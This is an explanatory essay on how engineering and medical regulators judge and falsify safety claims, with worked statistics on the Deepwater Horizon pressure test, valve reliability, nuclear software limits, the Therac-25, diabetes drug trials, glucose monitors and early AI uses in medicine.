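An operator can keep the burden of proof on itself by letting its safety claim expire. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that must eventually run for a billion hours without a critical failure. Only a few copies run in the first year, so the operator may need confidence for only 100,000 hours. If careful analysis of the design has given good grounds for confidence, about 10,000 hours of testing without a failure could be enough. The operator then uses the first year's record to justify the second year, and has to stop if it can't. Koopman objects to this method when it relies only on tests and accumulated mileage, but accepts it when there are sound reasons for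 confidence at the start. The method still exposes the earliest users to the most uncertainty, so they should know they are part of the test.

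## How have industrial operators and regulators judged safety claims?

NASA had years to act on the damaged seals, but on an oil rig, evidence against a safety claim may appear only hours before the dangerous step, and the crew has to recognise it immediately. The Deepwater Horizon crew had a suitable test in 2010, but nobody had written down what result would count as a failure. Chemical plant operators often do better, because they calculate a failure rate that can be checked against their own maintenance records. British nuclear regulators also limit in advance how much reliability anyone may claim for software.

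### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

The rig had just drilled BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and was about to leave it for another rig to complete later. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out of the well. The weight of the drilling mud also held them back, but the crew was going to replace much of the mud with seawater. This would lower the pressure at the bottom by about 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi), and if the cement leaked, oil and gas would enter the well. The crew could close the well if it noticed early, but not once gas had passed the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, and was rushing up to the rig.

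The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill describes three kinds of pressure test that the crew ran on 20 April. Two of them raised the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked out. The well passed both, but the added pressure never reached the cement at the bottom, so the well would have passed even with no working cement there.

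Only the negative-pressure test checked that cement. It had three steps:

1. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud up past the blowout preventer, then closes a rubber seal around the pipe so that the mud above no longer presses on the well.
2. It opens the pipe at the rig and lets fluid out until the pressure falls to zero.
3. It closes the pipe and watches the gauge. If the pressure rises, something is pushing into the well from outside.

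The crew tried this three times on the drill pipe.

| Attempt | Lowest pressure reached | Pressure after closing the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 260 psi | 1,262 psi |
| Second | 0 psi | at least 773 psi |
| Third | 0 psi | 1,400 psi |

After the first attempt, the crew found fluid leaking down past the rubber seal, which could have been a harmless cause of the pressure rise, so they tightened the seal. If the leak had been the only problem, the pressure should then have stayed at zero, but it rose twice more.

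A trainee who was present recalled that a senior member of the drilling crew blamed the 1,400 psi on a "bladder effect". On this theory, the mud above the rubber seal was pressing down on it and squeezing the fluid below. The trainee didn't remember anyone agreeing or disagreeing.

One of BP's supervisors then insisted on repeating the test on the kill line, a separate pipe from the rig to the blowout preventer, because BP had named that pipe in its permit application. Nothing flowed from the kill line for 30 minutes. The pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi, but at 8 p.m. the supervisors and crew declared the test a success.

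Both pipes opened into the same well, so they should have shown the same pressure. A blocked kill line could explain the difference, but the bladder effect couldn't, because pressure coming through the seal would have reached both pipes. BP had separated the mud from the seawater with 454 barrels of leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, which it would otherwise have had to ship ashore as hazardous waste. Some of this material may have clogged the kill line, in which case the zero reading there didn't show whether the cement was holding.

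The crew could have quickly reopened the drill pipe at the end of the test, which would probably have revealed that the well was connected to the oil reservoir, according to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). Instead, they began removing the rest of the mud. The first explosion came at about 9:49 p.m. The disaster killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and the well flowed into the sea for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling report says*.

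### A test without a failure criterion

All the companies involved now agree that a reading of 1,400 psi meant the well had failed the pressure test. The inquiry found several reasons why the people on the rig might not have treated it as a failure. No regulation or industry standard explained how to run the test or read the result, and the regulations didn't require BP to run one. BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, had no procedures for the test and had not formally trained their staff to run it. No policy required the supervisors to call an engineer on shore about confusing readings. Nobody appears to have calculated beforehand what the pressures should be, so a reading about 700 psi too high at the start of the test went unexplained.

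The inquiry concluded that the people running the test seemed to have assumed the well could not be flowing, and kept testing and looking for explanations until they had convinced themselves that it wasn't. They also had a reason to want the test to pass, because repairing the cement could have taken many days.

A written criterion would have helped only if it had been worded carefully. The well met even the strict-sounding criterion "no flow and no rise in pressure on the kill line for 30 minutes". A better rule would have covered every pipe open to the well and required work to stop at any pressure above zero until an engineer on shore had found the cause.

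BP could also have relied less on the test and kept the option to stop. The chief counsel's team pointed out that BP could have set another plug before removing the mud, or kept the blowout preventer closed while removing it.

US regulators have since made the test compulsory on offshore wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed, through a 2012 Federal Register rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf*. Operators must submit their test procedure and pass criteria for approval, and have two barriers in place before they start. If pressure builds up or fluid flows, they must investigate immediately, and they need permission to retest after a confirmed failure. This is a proper falsification condition, but the operator carries out the investigation, so a crew could still explain away a bad result with something like the bladder effect.

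### Calculating a valve's probability of failure

The process industries, such as chemicals and gas, have a standard method for calculating how often a safety system will fail. IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 for these industries, covers safety instrumented systems. These systems use sensors, a controller and devices like valves to bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong.

A shutdown valve usually stands open for months. If it sticks, nobody notices until a test or a real emergency. Suppose valves of a certain type develop hidden dangerous faults at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds and repairs all of them. The chance that a valve has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when this is small. An emergency might come at any moment between tests, so the average probability of failure on demand is

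(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Put another way, a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half a test interval on average.

If a valve develops 2 hidden dangerous faults per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failing when needed is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088. It would fail in about 1 emergency in 114. Safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) requires an average between 0.001 and 0.01, so the valve is just within that range. The sensor and controller can also fail, so for the whole system to meet SIL 2, their combined probability of failure can be only about 0.0012.

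The result depends on the assumed test interval and fault rate. Testing every six months halves the probability, while testing every two years doubles it and takes the valve out of SIL 2. To meet its limit of 1 in 1,000 with a test every six months, the earlier valve would need a fault rate below about 0.46 per million hours.

A test that misses some faults can raise the probability of failure as much as a late test. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of the dangerous faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The missed faults are a small share of the total, but each stays hidden ten times longer, so the average probability of failure rises to about 0.017 and the valve no longer meets SIL 2.

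The average also doesn't show that the probability rises steadily over the year, from almost zero just after a test to about 1.75% just before the next. It passes 1% after roughly seven months. A plant that tests its valves in April and has most of its emergencies in winter would do worse than the calculated average.

### How many failures would refute the claim?

An operator can easily check an assumed fault rate if the plant has enough valves. Twenty of these valves in service for five years run for a total of 876,000 hours, so at the assumed rate the operator should expect about 1.75 dangerous faults. If the faults are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of six or more is 0.9%. The operator could therefore commit in advance to withdrawing the assumed rate if six or more occur.

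The table shows how well this rule would work, along with an earlier warning at four.

| True faults per million hours | Average probability of failure on demand | Chance of four or more faults | Chance of six or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as claimed) | 0.0088 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 46% | 14% |
| 6 | 0.026 | 77% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.044 | 97% | 87% |

A threshold of six faults works well for catching very bad valves but poorly for catching those slightly outside SIL 2. Valves with twice the claimed fault rate would fail on about 1 emergency in 57, yet they would reach six faults only 14% of the time. It seems sensible to investigate at four faults and withdraw the claim at six. A false alarm at four would lead to an unnecessary investigation, which is much less serious than a gas release.

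The operator also doesn't have to wait five years to withdraw the claim. If the claimed rate were correct, the chance of three faults in the first year would be only about 0.6%. Treating three first-year faults as a second reason to withdraw would raise the total chance of withdrawing a true claim to at most about 1.5%.

Even five years without a valve failure would not establish the claim, because the operator could say with 95% confidence only that the average probability of failure was below about 0.015. Showing that it was below 0.01 would take about seven and a half years without a failure. Staff also have to record how each valve behaves before they clean or oil it, or the record will leave out the faults that maintenance fixed.

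IEC 61511 requires operators to compare failure rates in service with the rates assumed in the design, and to define what they will do if the real rate is higher. They must also check whether emergencies occur more often than the risk assessment assumed. The standard lets operators choose how many failures count as contradicting the assumed rate, so it helps to set that number before the first failure.

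If the sixth fault does appear, the best estimate of the fault rate becomes 6.8 per million hours, and the average probability of failure is about 0.03. Testing every three and a half months instead of every year would bring that probability back to 0.0088. But six faults are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as 13.5 per million hours, so a cautious operator would test about every two months to stay within SIL 2. If all six valves stuck because of the same grease, it would be better to change the grease as well and start a new record.

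### A limit on claims for reactor software

This approach works because valves fail often enough for a plant to count the failures. Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor should almost never face a real emergency, and every copy contains the same faults. Few operators could collect enough experience to contradict a claim of one failure in 100,000 demands, so British regulators judge the evidence beforehand.

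In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best claim that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. The claim normally has to hold with 95% to 99% confidence. At 99%, statistical testing would take 46,000 failure-free demands, the same figure as in IEC's table. Without a robust justification, ONR starts by assuming about three failures in every ten demands.

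To claim more, the operator needs evidence that the developers specified, built and tested the system to a high standard. It also needs evidence from people independent of the supplier, who examine the finished software, preferably by different methods. If they find a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine the development process for similar errors, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

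This deals well with a supplier that repairs each fault and keeps the original claim, though inspectors are left to judge what counts as "a significant number". ONR also tells inspectors to reject any claim that a system detects 100% of its own hardware faults. They must assume, as in the valve calculation, that a hidden fault remains until the next test that could find it.

ONR says that better methods might one day support a stronger claim than its limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. An operator that wants to make such a claim has to justify it before relying on it. The guidance is due for its next major review in December 2026.

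### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Sizewell B, a reactor on England's east coast, needed more reliability than this limit allows for one computer. For its most frequent faults, the claim was that protection would fail only once in 10 million demands. Its designers used a computer-based primary system and a secondary system with no computer. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989).

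ONR's guidance gives typical figures of 1 failure in 1,000 demands for Sizewell B's primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary, which multiply to 1 in 10 million. An earlier assessment by ONR's predecessor, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the claim for the primary system alone as 1 in 10,000, but gives the same total.

Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently, and Knight and Leveson did not find such independence in separately written programs. A simple hardware system can't share a software fault with a computer, but it might share a mistaken requirement or a power supply. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, reported that such common-mode failures, rather than random breakdowns, limited what the designers could claim for the two systems.

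The regulator also put the burden of proof on the operator. According to another ministerial answer, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, inspectors would not allow the primary system's software to operate until the company had made an acceptable safety case.

### The claim that regulators rejected

In the late 2000s, the French companies EDF and AREVA proposed building the UK EPR, a new reactor for Britain. It relied for protection on two computer systems, with claimed failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Together they were supposed to fail only once in a billion demands. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this was a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's requirement, although methods for checking such claims had not improved to match.

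HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* explains why the regulator objected. The reliability claim for the first system was ten times stronger than the normal limit, which also appeared in advice to the French regulator. The claim for the second system was at the limit, even though HSE knew of no evidence that its developers had followed nuclear standards for protection systems. The same company had originally developed both systems. Less important systems could also send commands to the main protection system, so a fault in one of them might spread. HSE expected the reliability figures to be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate".

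EDF and AREVA had tried less demanding reliability figures in their risk model, which raised the estimated risk close to or above a level that HSE used as a basic safety threshold. The design apparently needed the higher figures, but that need was not evidence that the software would achieve them.

The companies agreed to reduce both claims and add a backup system without a computer.

| | Original claim | Revised claim |
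|---|---|---|
| Main computer system | 1 failure in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second computer system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computer backup | None | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying the revised figures gives one in a billion again, but the new total is much easier to defend because it depends less on the two computer systems being independent. In the worst case, the second computer fails every time the main one does, so both fail together once in 10,000 demands. If the backup is independent of them, all three fail together once in 10 million demands, the same as Sizewell B. Under the same worst-case assumption, the original design would have relied on the main computer alone, for which HSE would normally accept a claim no stronger than one failure in 10,000 demands.

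HSE treated the changes as grounds to continue its assessment, not as final proof that the design was safe. ONR still expects a simple hardware backup when a function needs more reliability than can be justified for one computer. It will consider two different computer systems as a special case, but says that showing them to be independent remains an open question despite a lot of research.

### As low as reasonably practicable

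A reactor that meets its numerical limits may still not be safe enough under British law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its expected benefit.

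The valve already meets SIL 2, so an operator concerned only with that fixed limit could keep testing it once a year. Testing it twice a year would lower its probability of failure by about 0.0044. If an emergency occurs once in ten years and a release would do £20 million of harm, the extra test would prevent an expected £8,760 of harm a year.

| Yearly cost of the extra test | Cost compared with benefit | Likely answer under ALARP |
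|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 0.6 times | Do the test |
| £15,000 | 1.7 times | Probably do it, because the cost isn't grossly disproportionate |
| £200,000 | 23 times | Probably don't |

There is no agreed factor at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE says the bias towards safety depends on the circumstances, so two reasonable inspectors could disagree about the middle row. Someone also has to put a price on injury and death, which is a value judgement.

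HSE's framework uses ALARP alongside fixed limits. Some risks are too high to accept whatever the benefits, and others are so low that regulators would not normally ask operators to reduce them further. People may accept a risk between these limits in return for a benefit, provided the risk is ALARP. The legal duty applies at every level, however, so an operator must still take an easy precaution even when the risk is very low.

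A claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) can turn out to be false even if nothing has gone wrong. HSE noted that a similar plant, the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland, had a hardware backup, and took this as a sign that one was reasonably practicable in Britain. This made it hard for EDF and AREVA to argue that a backup was too difficult to build. Operators therefore need to track what their competitors install as well as their own failures.

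Under ALARP, an operator can exaggerate costs or overlook alternatives, and outsiders may find this hard to prove. A fixed limit is easier to test but gives the operator no reason to improve the plant once it meets the limit. The two worked well together in the EPR case, where the limit on software exposed a claim that the evidence couldn't support, and ALARP gave the regulator a reason to ask for the backup.

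Britain is now trying to make this process less burdensome. The government has issued nine principles for applying ALARP, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation* reports that they call for flexibility in how operators demonstrate it. That could save a lot of unnecessary paperwork, but it also makes it more important for operators to record which alternatives they considered and what would make them reconsider.

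### AI in nuclear plants

Regulators have much less experience with AI. *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026) describes how ONR and several nuclear companies explored two possible uses of machine learning to interpret and sort images. They found no fundamental reason why the proposals couldn't fit the existing rules, but the report is not a formal regulatory position. Few nuclear plants anywhere use AI in operation, particularly for functions related to safety.

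The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a time, as long as the operator keeps the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. It suggests extra protection during commissioning and early operation, until people understand how the system fails. This arrangement resembles the expiring claims Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, if the operator also says in advance what evidence would justify removing the protection.

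HSE argued successfully against the EPR by pointing to another plant with a hardware backup. That kind of argument is not yet available for most AI, because an inspector who thinks an operator should do more may have no similar plant to cite. After an earlier trial, British regulators said there was "limited established relevant good practice" for judging AI, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*.

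Some of the existing methods work better than others for neural networks. Suppose an operator uses a neural network to pick out dangerous items in images of nuclear waste, and claims that it misses at most 1 in 100. About 460 dangerous items recognised in a row would support this with 99% confidence, provided they are a random sample of the dangerous items the network will process and somebody knows the correct answers. Examining the program's code, another of ONR's methods, would probably reveal less, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training. A simple radiation detector on the conveyor carrying the waste could serve as an independent backup for items that emit enough radiation to set it off.

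According to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators also list as a benefit that operators could retrain AI dynamically so that it improves with experience. This is hard to reconcile with such tests, because the 460 successes came from the program as it was before retraining. An operator could keep the tested version in charge while the retrained one runs alongside it without controlling anything, and switch only after the new version has passed its own test.

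## How are safety claims tested in medicine?

British nuclear regulators expect a simple hardware backup when an operator can't rely on a single computer. In the early 1980s, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, whose main business was nuclear reactors, left many such backups out of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, and relied on software instead. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Medical regulators now often set a numerical limit on a particular harm before a company runs its trial, so the company can't explain away a bad result afterwards. This works well for that harm but can miss others.

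### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. For X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times stronger, aimed at a target that a turntable had to move into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software checks.

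*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, by its manufacturer, AECL, in March 1983. AECL drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes, and assigned probabilities to the causes. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, but its report didn't justify this number. The report also left out programming errors because AECL assumed that tests had already reduced them.

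By the rule of three, it would take about 300 billion trials without an error to support an error rate of one in 100 billion. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures, 2,700 hours of use would only rule out failure rates above about one per 900 hours.

The overdoses began in June 1985. A normal single dose is about 200 rads.

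| Date and place | Estimated dose and outcome | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 rads; the patient lost a breast and the use of her arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads; severe hip damage | Blamed a switch and redesigned it |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Dose unknown; lasting skin damage | Ruled out any malfunction or operator error |
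| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads; the patient died | Called an overdose impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 rads; the patient died | Acknowledged a software fault after the hospital's physicist reproduced it |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads; the patient died | Found a different software fault |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL couldn't reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that indicated the turntable's position, and in September 1985 it told hospitals that its modifications had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident, and four more patients then received overdoses.

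When AECL claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety, hospitals had been using the Therac-25 for about two and a half years, and two patients had received overdoses. If overdoses had become 100,000 times rarer, the next would have been expected in roughly 125,000 years, but it happened about three months later. AECL could have replied that its figure covered only the switch, but hospital staff understood it as a claim about the whole machine. A physicist at Yakima later cited the figure to explain why "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". Staff there x-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the striped pattern of her burn.

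AECL had not named any observation that would make it withdraw either number. So when a patient was burned, people trusted the number and looked for another cause, when they should have doubted the number. The machine's own readings were too low because the strong beam overwhelmed its radiation detectors. At Tyler, the screen showed 6 units of the 202 prescribed, and the operator pressed a key to continue. This was normal practice because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons, up to 40 times on some days at one clinic. AECL could have promised that after any unexplained burn in a treated area, it would stop every machine until somebody had measured the dose independently.

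The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, that record only ruled out accident rates above about 0.6% per patient. Conditions also changed over that time as the operator learned to type faster. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the fault, which occurred only when someone corrected the treatment mode and finished editing within about eight seconds.

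The Therac-20 contained the same fault. At the University of Chicago, new students often blew its fuses by editing the settings in unusual ways, but its hardware kept the beam off and nobody was hurt.

The second fault at Yakima resembled the counter that Daniels and Tudor use as an example. A one-byte variable returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. AECL's fix for the Tyler fault would not have corrected this one, but AECL said that other safety changes it had planned after Tyler, and had not yet installed at Yakima, would have prevented the accident.

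In February 1987, the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The repairs the FDA later approved included a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse. An FDA official wrote that he could not be certain every software problem was gone, but was confident that the new protections would prevent catastrophic harm. His claim was more modest than AECL's but much easier to test, because an engineer can send the circuit an excessive pulse and see whether it stops the beam.

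### A limit on heart risk

The harm from a drug is often a small increase in a problem that is already common. When a diabetic patient has a heart attack, the doctor usually can't tell whether a diabetes drug caused it. In 2007, a study that pooled earlier trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug sold as Avandia, raised the risk of heart attacks (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*). In December 2008, the FDA issued guidance on how companies should show that a new diabetes drug does not increase heart risk unacceptably.

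The company had to compare major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, between patients on the new drug and a control group. The result was a risk ratio, where 1 means no difference and 2 means twice the risk. Before approval, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. An independent committee, set up in advance, was to decide which events counted.

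This rule puts the burden of proof on the company. If the company only had to find no statistically significant increase in risk, a small trial would usually pass, because it could hardly detect one. Under the 2008 guidance, a small trial usually fails because its confidence interval is too wide. If the two groups are the same size and together have D events, split equally, the upper limit is approximately

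e^(1.96 × 2/√D)

Chance will usually make the split slightly unequal, so a company that wants a harmless drug to pass needs more events than this formula gives.

| Upper limit required | Events needed if both groups have equal numbers | Events needed for a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 45 | 122 |
| 1.3 | 224 | 611 |

The FDA split the test in two because the stricter limit required five times as many events. A company could collect about 120 events before approval, but collecting 600 often required thousands of patients and several years. A drug that met the stricter limit might still raise heart risk by almost 30%.

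Saxagliptin, another diabetes drug, passed easily. Benjamin Scirica and colleagues (2013) followed 16,492 patients for about two years in *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*. In total, 613 patients on the drug and 609 on placebo had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. The risk ratio was 1.00, with an upper limit of 1.12.

In the trial, 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo, or about one extra admission for every 140 patients. The risk ratio was 1.27, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.51. FDA's limits did not apply to this result, because heart failure admissions weren't part of the trial's main outcome. If they had applied, saxagliptin would have met the limit for approval but missed the stricter one.

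Heart failure was one of several secondary outcomes in the saxagliptin trial, so the difference was more likely to arise by chance than if the researchers had tested only one outcome. A large trial of sitagliptin, a drug of the same type, found no increase in heart failure. The FDA still added a heart failure warning to saxagliptin's label in 2016.

A falsification condition covers only the harm it specifies. Doctors learned about the heart failure because the researchers had also recorded harms outside the main outcome. A company should therefore commit in advance to a limit on the harm it most expects, and also measure harms it doesn't expect.

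In 2018, after a decade of trials, FDA asked an advisory committee to discuss the value of each recommendation in the guidance, including the two limits. By 2020, according to Mezher, none of the trials had found the increased risk that the guidance was written to detect. In March that year, FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a broader safety evaluation in a new draft. Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* reports that companies would instead run longer trials before approval, with more varied patients. The draft recommended at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug and set minimum numbers of older patients and patients with kidney or heart disease.

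The new approach may detect harms that nobody thought to look for, but it is less able to measure a moderate increase in a common harm. Suppose a drug increases heart failure admissions as much as saxagliptin appeared to, in patients with the same underlying risk. With 4,000 patient-years on the drug and 4,000 on placebo, we would expect about 71 admissions on the drug and 56 on placebo. A trial of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

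### Glucose monitors that control insulin

An automated insulin system adjusts doses many times a day. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. The pump can stop delivering insulin, but it can't remove what is already in the body, which may keep working for hours. The person can eat sugar to compensate, but they may be asleep or not notice the problem in time.

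In March 2018, the FDA created a class of monitors for this purpose. Its *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added the requirements to US regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355. The manufacturer must compare the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. Doctors generally treat glucose values below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as low.

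| Monitor's reading | Close to the laboratory value | Not far from the laboratory value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Each percentage is a lower 95% confidence limit, so a manufacturer can't pass with a few readings that happened to be accurate. Separate limits for each glucose range also prevent good results at ordinary levels from offsetting bad ones at low levels, where errors are more dangerous.

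During the study, the monitor must never show more than 180 mg/dL when the true value is below 70, because the system might then give insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low. It must also never show less than 70 when the true value is above 180, because the system might withhold insulin that the person needs. A single reading of either kind refutes the claim. There are also limits on wrong trends. For example, when glucose is falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, no more than 1% of readings may show it rising by more than 1.

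"Never" here covers only the sensors in the study. Suppose the study includes 10,000 readings above 180 from 200 sensors, and the true value is never below 70. If the readings were independent, the error rate would be below about 3 in 10,000. But one badly made sensor might produce many wrong readings, so it is safer to count sensors. Finding no bad sensors among 200 only rules out a defect rate above about 1.5%. Someone who changes sensors every ten days could still get a bad one about every two years.

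Sensors made later can also differ from those in the study. In November 2025, Abbott warned that about 3 million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors might give falsely low readings because of a problem on one production line. It had reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths that might be connected. FDA's rule requires manufacturing controls, but a clinical study can't reveal a production fault that appears afterwards.

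The same regulation covers glucose monitors with different permitted uses. FDA's product database lists one type that may send readings to an automated insulin system, and another that is only for people who control their own treatment and excludes automated dosing. A person may notice that a reading doesn't fit how they feel and check it with a finger-prick test. A pump has no such check unless its designers add one, so evidence that supports using a monitor for self-managed treatment doesn't automatically support using it for automated dosing.

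### AI devices that change after approval

The Therac-25's repairs also needed testing, and in 1986 the FDA told AECL that "rigorous testing must be performed each time a modification is made". Testing every change is a heavy burden for manufacturers that want to retrain AI devices every few months. A manufacturer also normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety.

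Since 2022, US law has allowed FDA to approve some changes to medical devices in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA's guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. The plan includes the test results a new version must achieve. If a version falls short, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan generally needs its own review if it could affect safety.

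This is close to a falsification condition for each update, and it solves part of the problem that nuclear regulators face with retraining. But the plan must also limit how many versions the manufacturer may test, or a poor one may pass by luck, like a clean batch among the valve supplier's twenty. Testing every version on the same cases is also a problem, because engineers might gradually adapt the program to them.

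A version that is better on average can still be worse for some patients. For instance, retraining might improve results for adults but make them slightly worse for children, who are a small part of the test set. The manufacturer would notice only if the plan set a separate limit for children, just as FDA's rule for glucose monitors sets separate limits for low readings.

### AI that renews prescriptions

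Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Patients choose from about 190 medicines and answer questions from a chatbot called Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). For each group of medicines, the company's doctors review the first 250 requests before the system sends a renewal, and the next 1,000 after it does. From then on, the system calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it.

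Utah is the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). But doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. The head of the board said he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. None of the five people then overseeing it was a doctor.

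Gradually reducing review is sensible, but the samples are small. If doctors found no dangerous renewals in the first 250 reviews, the rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none in all 1,250, the limit would be about 0.24%, or 1 in 400, for that group of medicines. Utah could also decide in advance that one dangerous renewal would return the whole group to full review.

Doctronic reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Its data show 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic. Six hundred prescription renewals without harm would only rule out harm rates above about 0.5%, and only if the company would have heard about any harm. It might not have, because a patient with a bad reaction may go to a different doctor weeks later. The 97% is also hard to interpret, because refusing a harmless renewal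 and approving a dangerous one both count as disagreement. The figure would be more informative if the doctors decided before seeing the AI's answer and the company reported the two kinds of disagreement separately.

Mesko (2026) argues in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* that AI should get as much autonomy as the evidence and safeguards justify. This is reasonable, but to apply it, Utah needs to say how many dangerous prescription renewals it would accept, and compare the harm from those renewals with the harm to patients who run out of medicine because they can't see a doctor.

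### Robots that operate on their own

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect it to the body. Cutting the main bile duct by mistake can cause lifelong injury. By most estimates, surgeons make this mistake in fewer than 1 in 200 keyhole gallbladder removals.

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do the clipping and cutting. One AI model looks at the scene and gives instructions in words, including corrections when something goes wrong, and another turns them into movements. The robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders it tried, without a surgeon intervening. The procedure has 17 tasks, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, and the robot took longer than a human surgeon.

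Eight gallbladder removals without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence. Counting the 17 tasks in each operation separately doesn't lower this limit. The 136 successful tasks limit the failure rate to about 2.2% per task if the tasks are independent, but a robot with that failure rate would fail at least one task in 31% of operations. Showing that the failure rate per operation is below 0.5%, roughly the upper end of the estimates for surgeons' bile duct injuries, would take about 600 successful operations in a row.

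The gallbladders also came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Even 600 successes on such organs would not establish that the robot was safe in a living patient.

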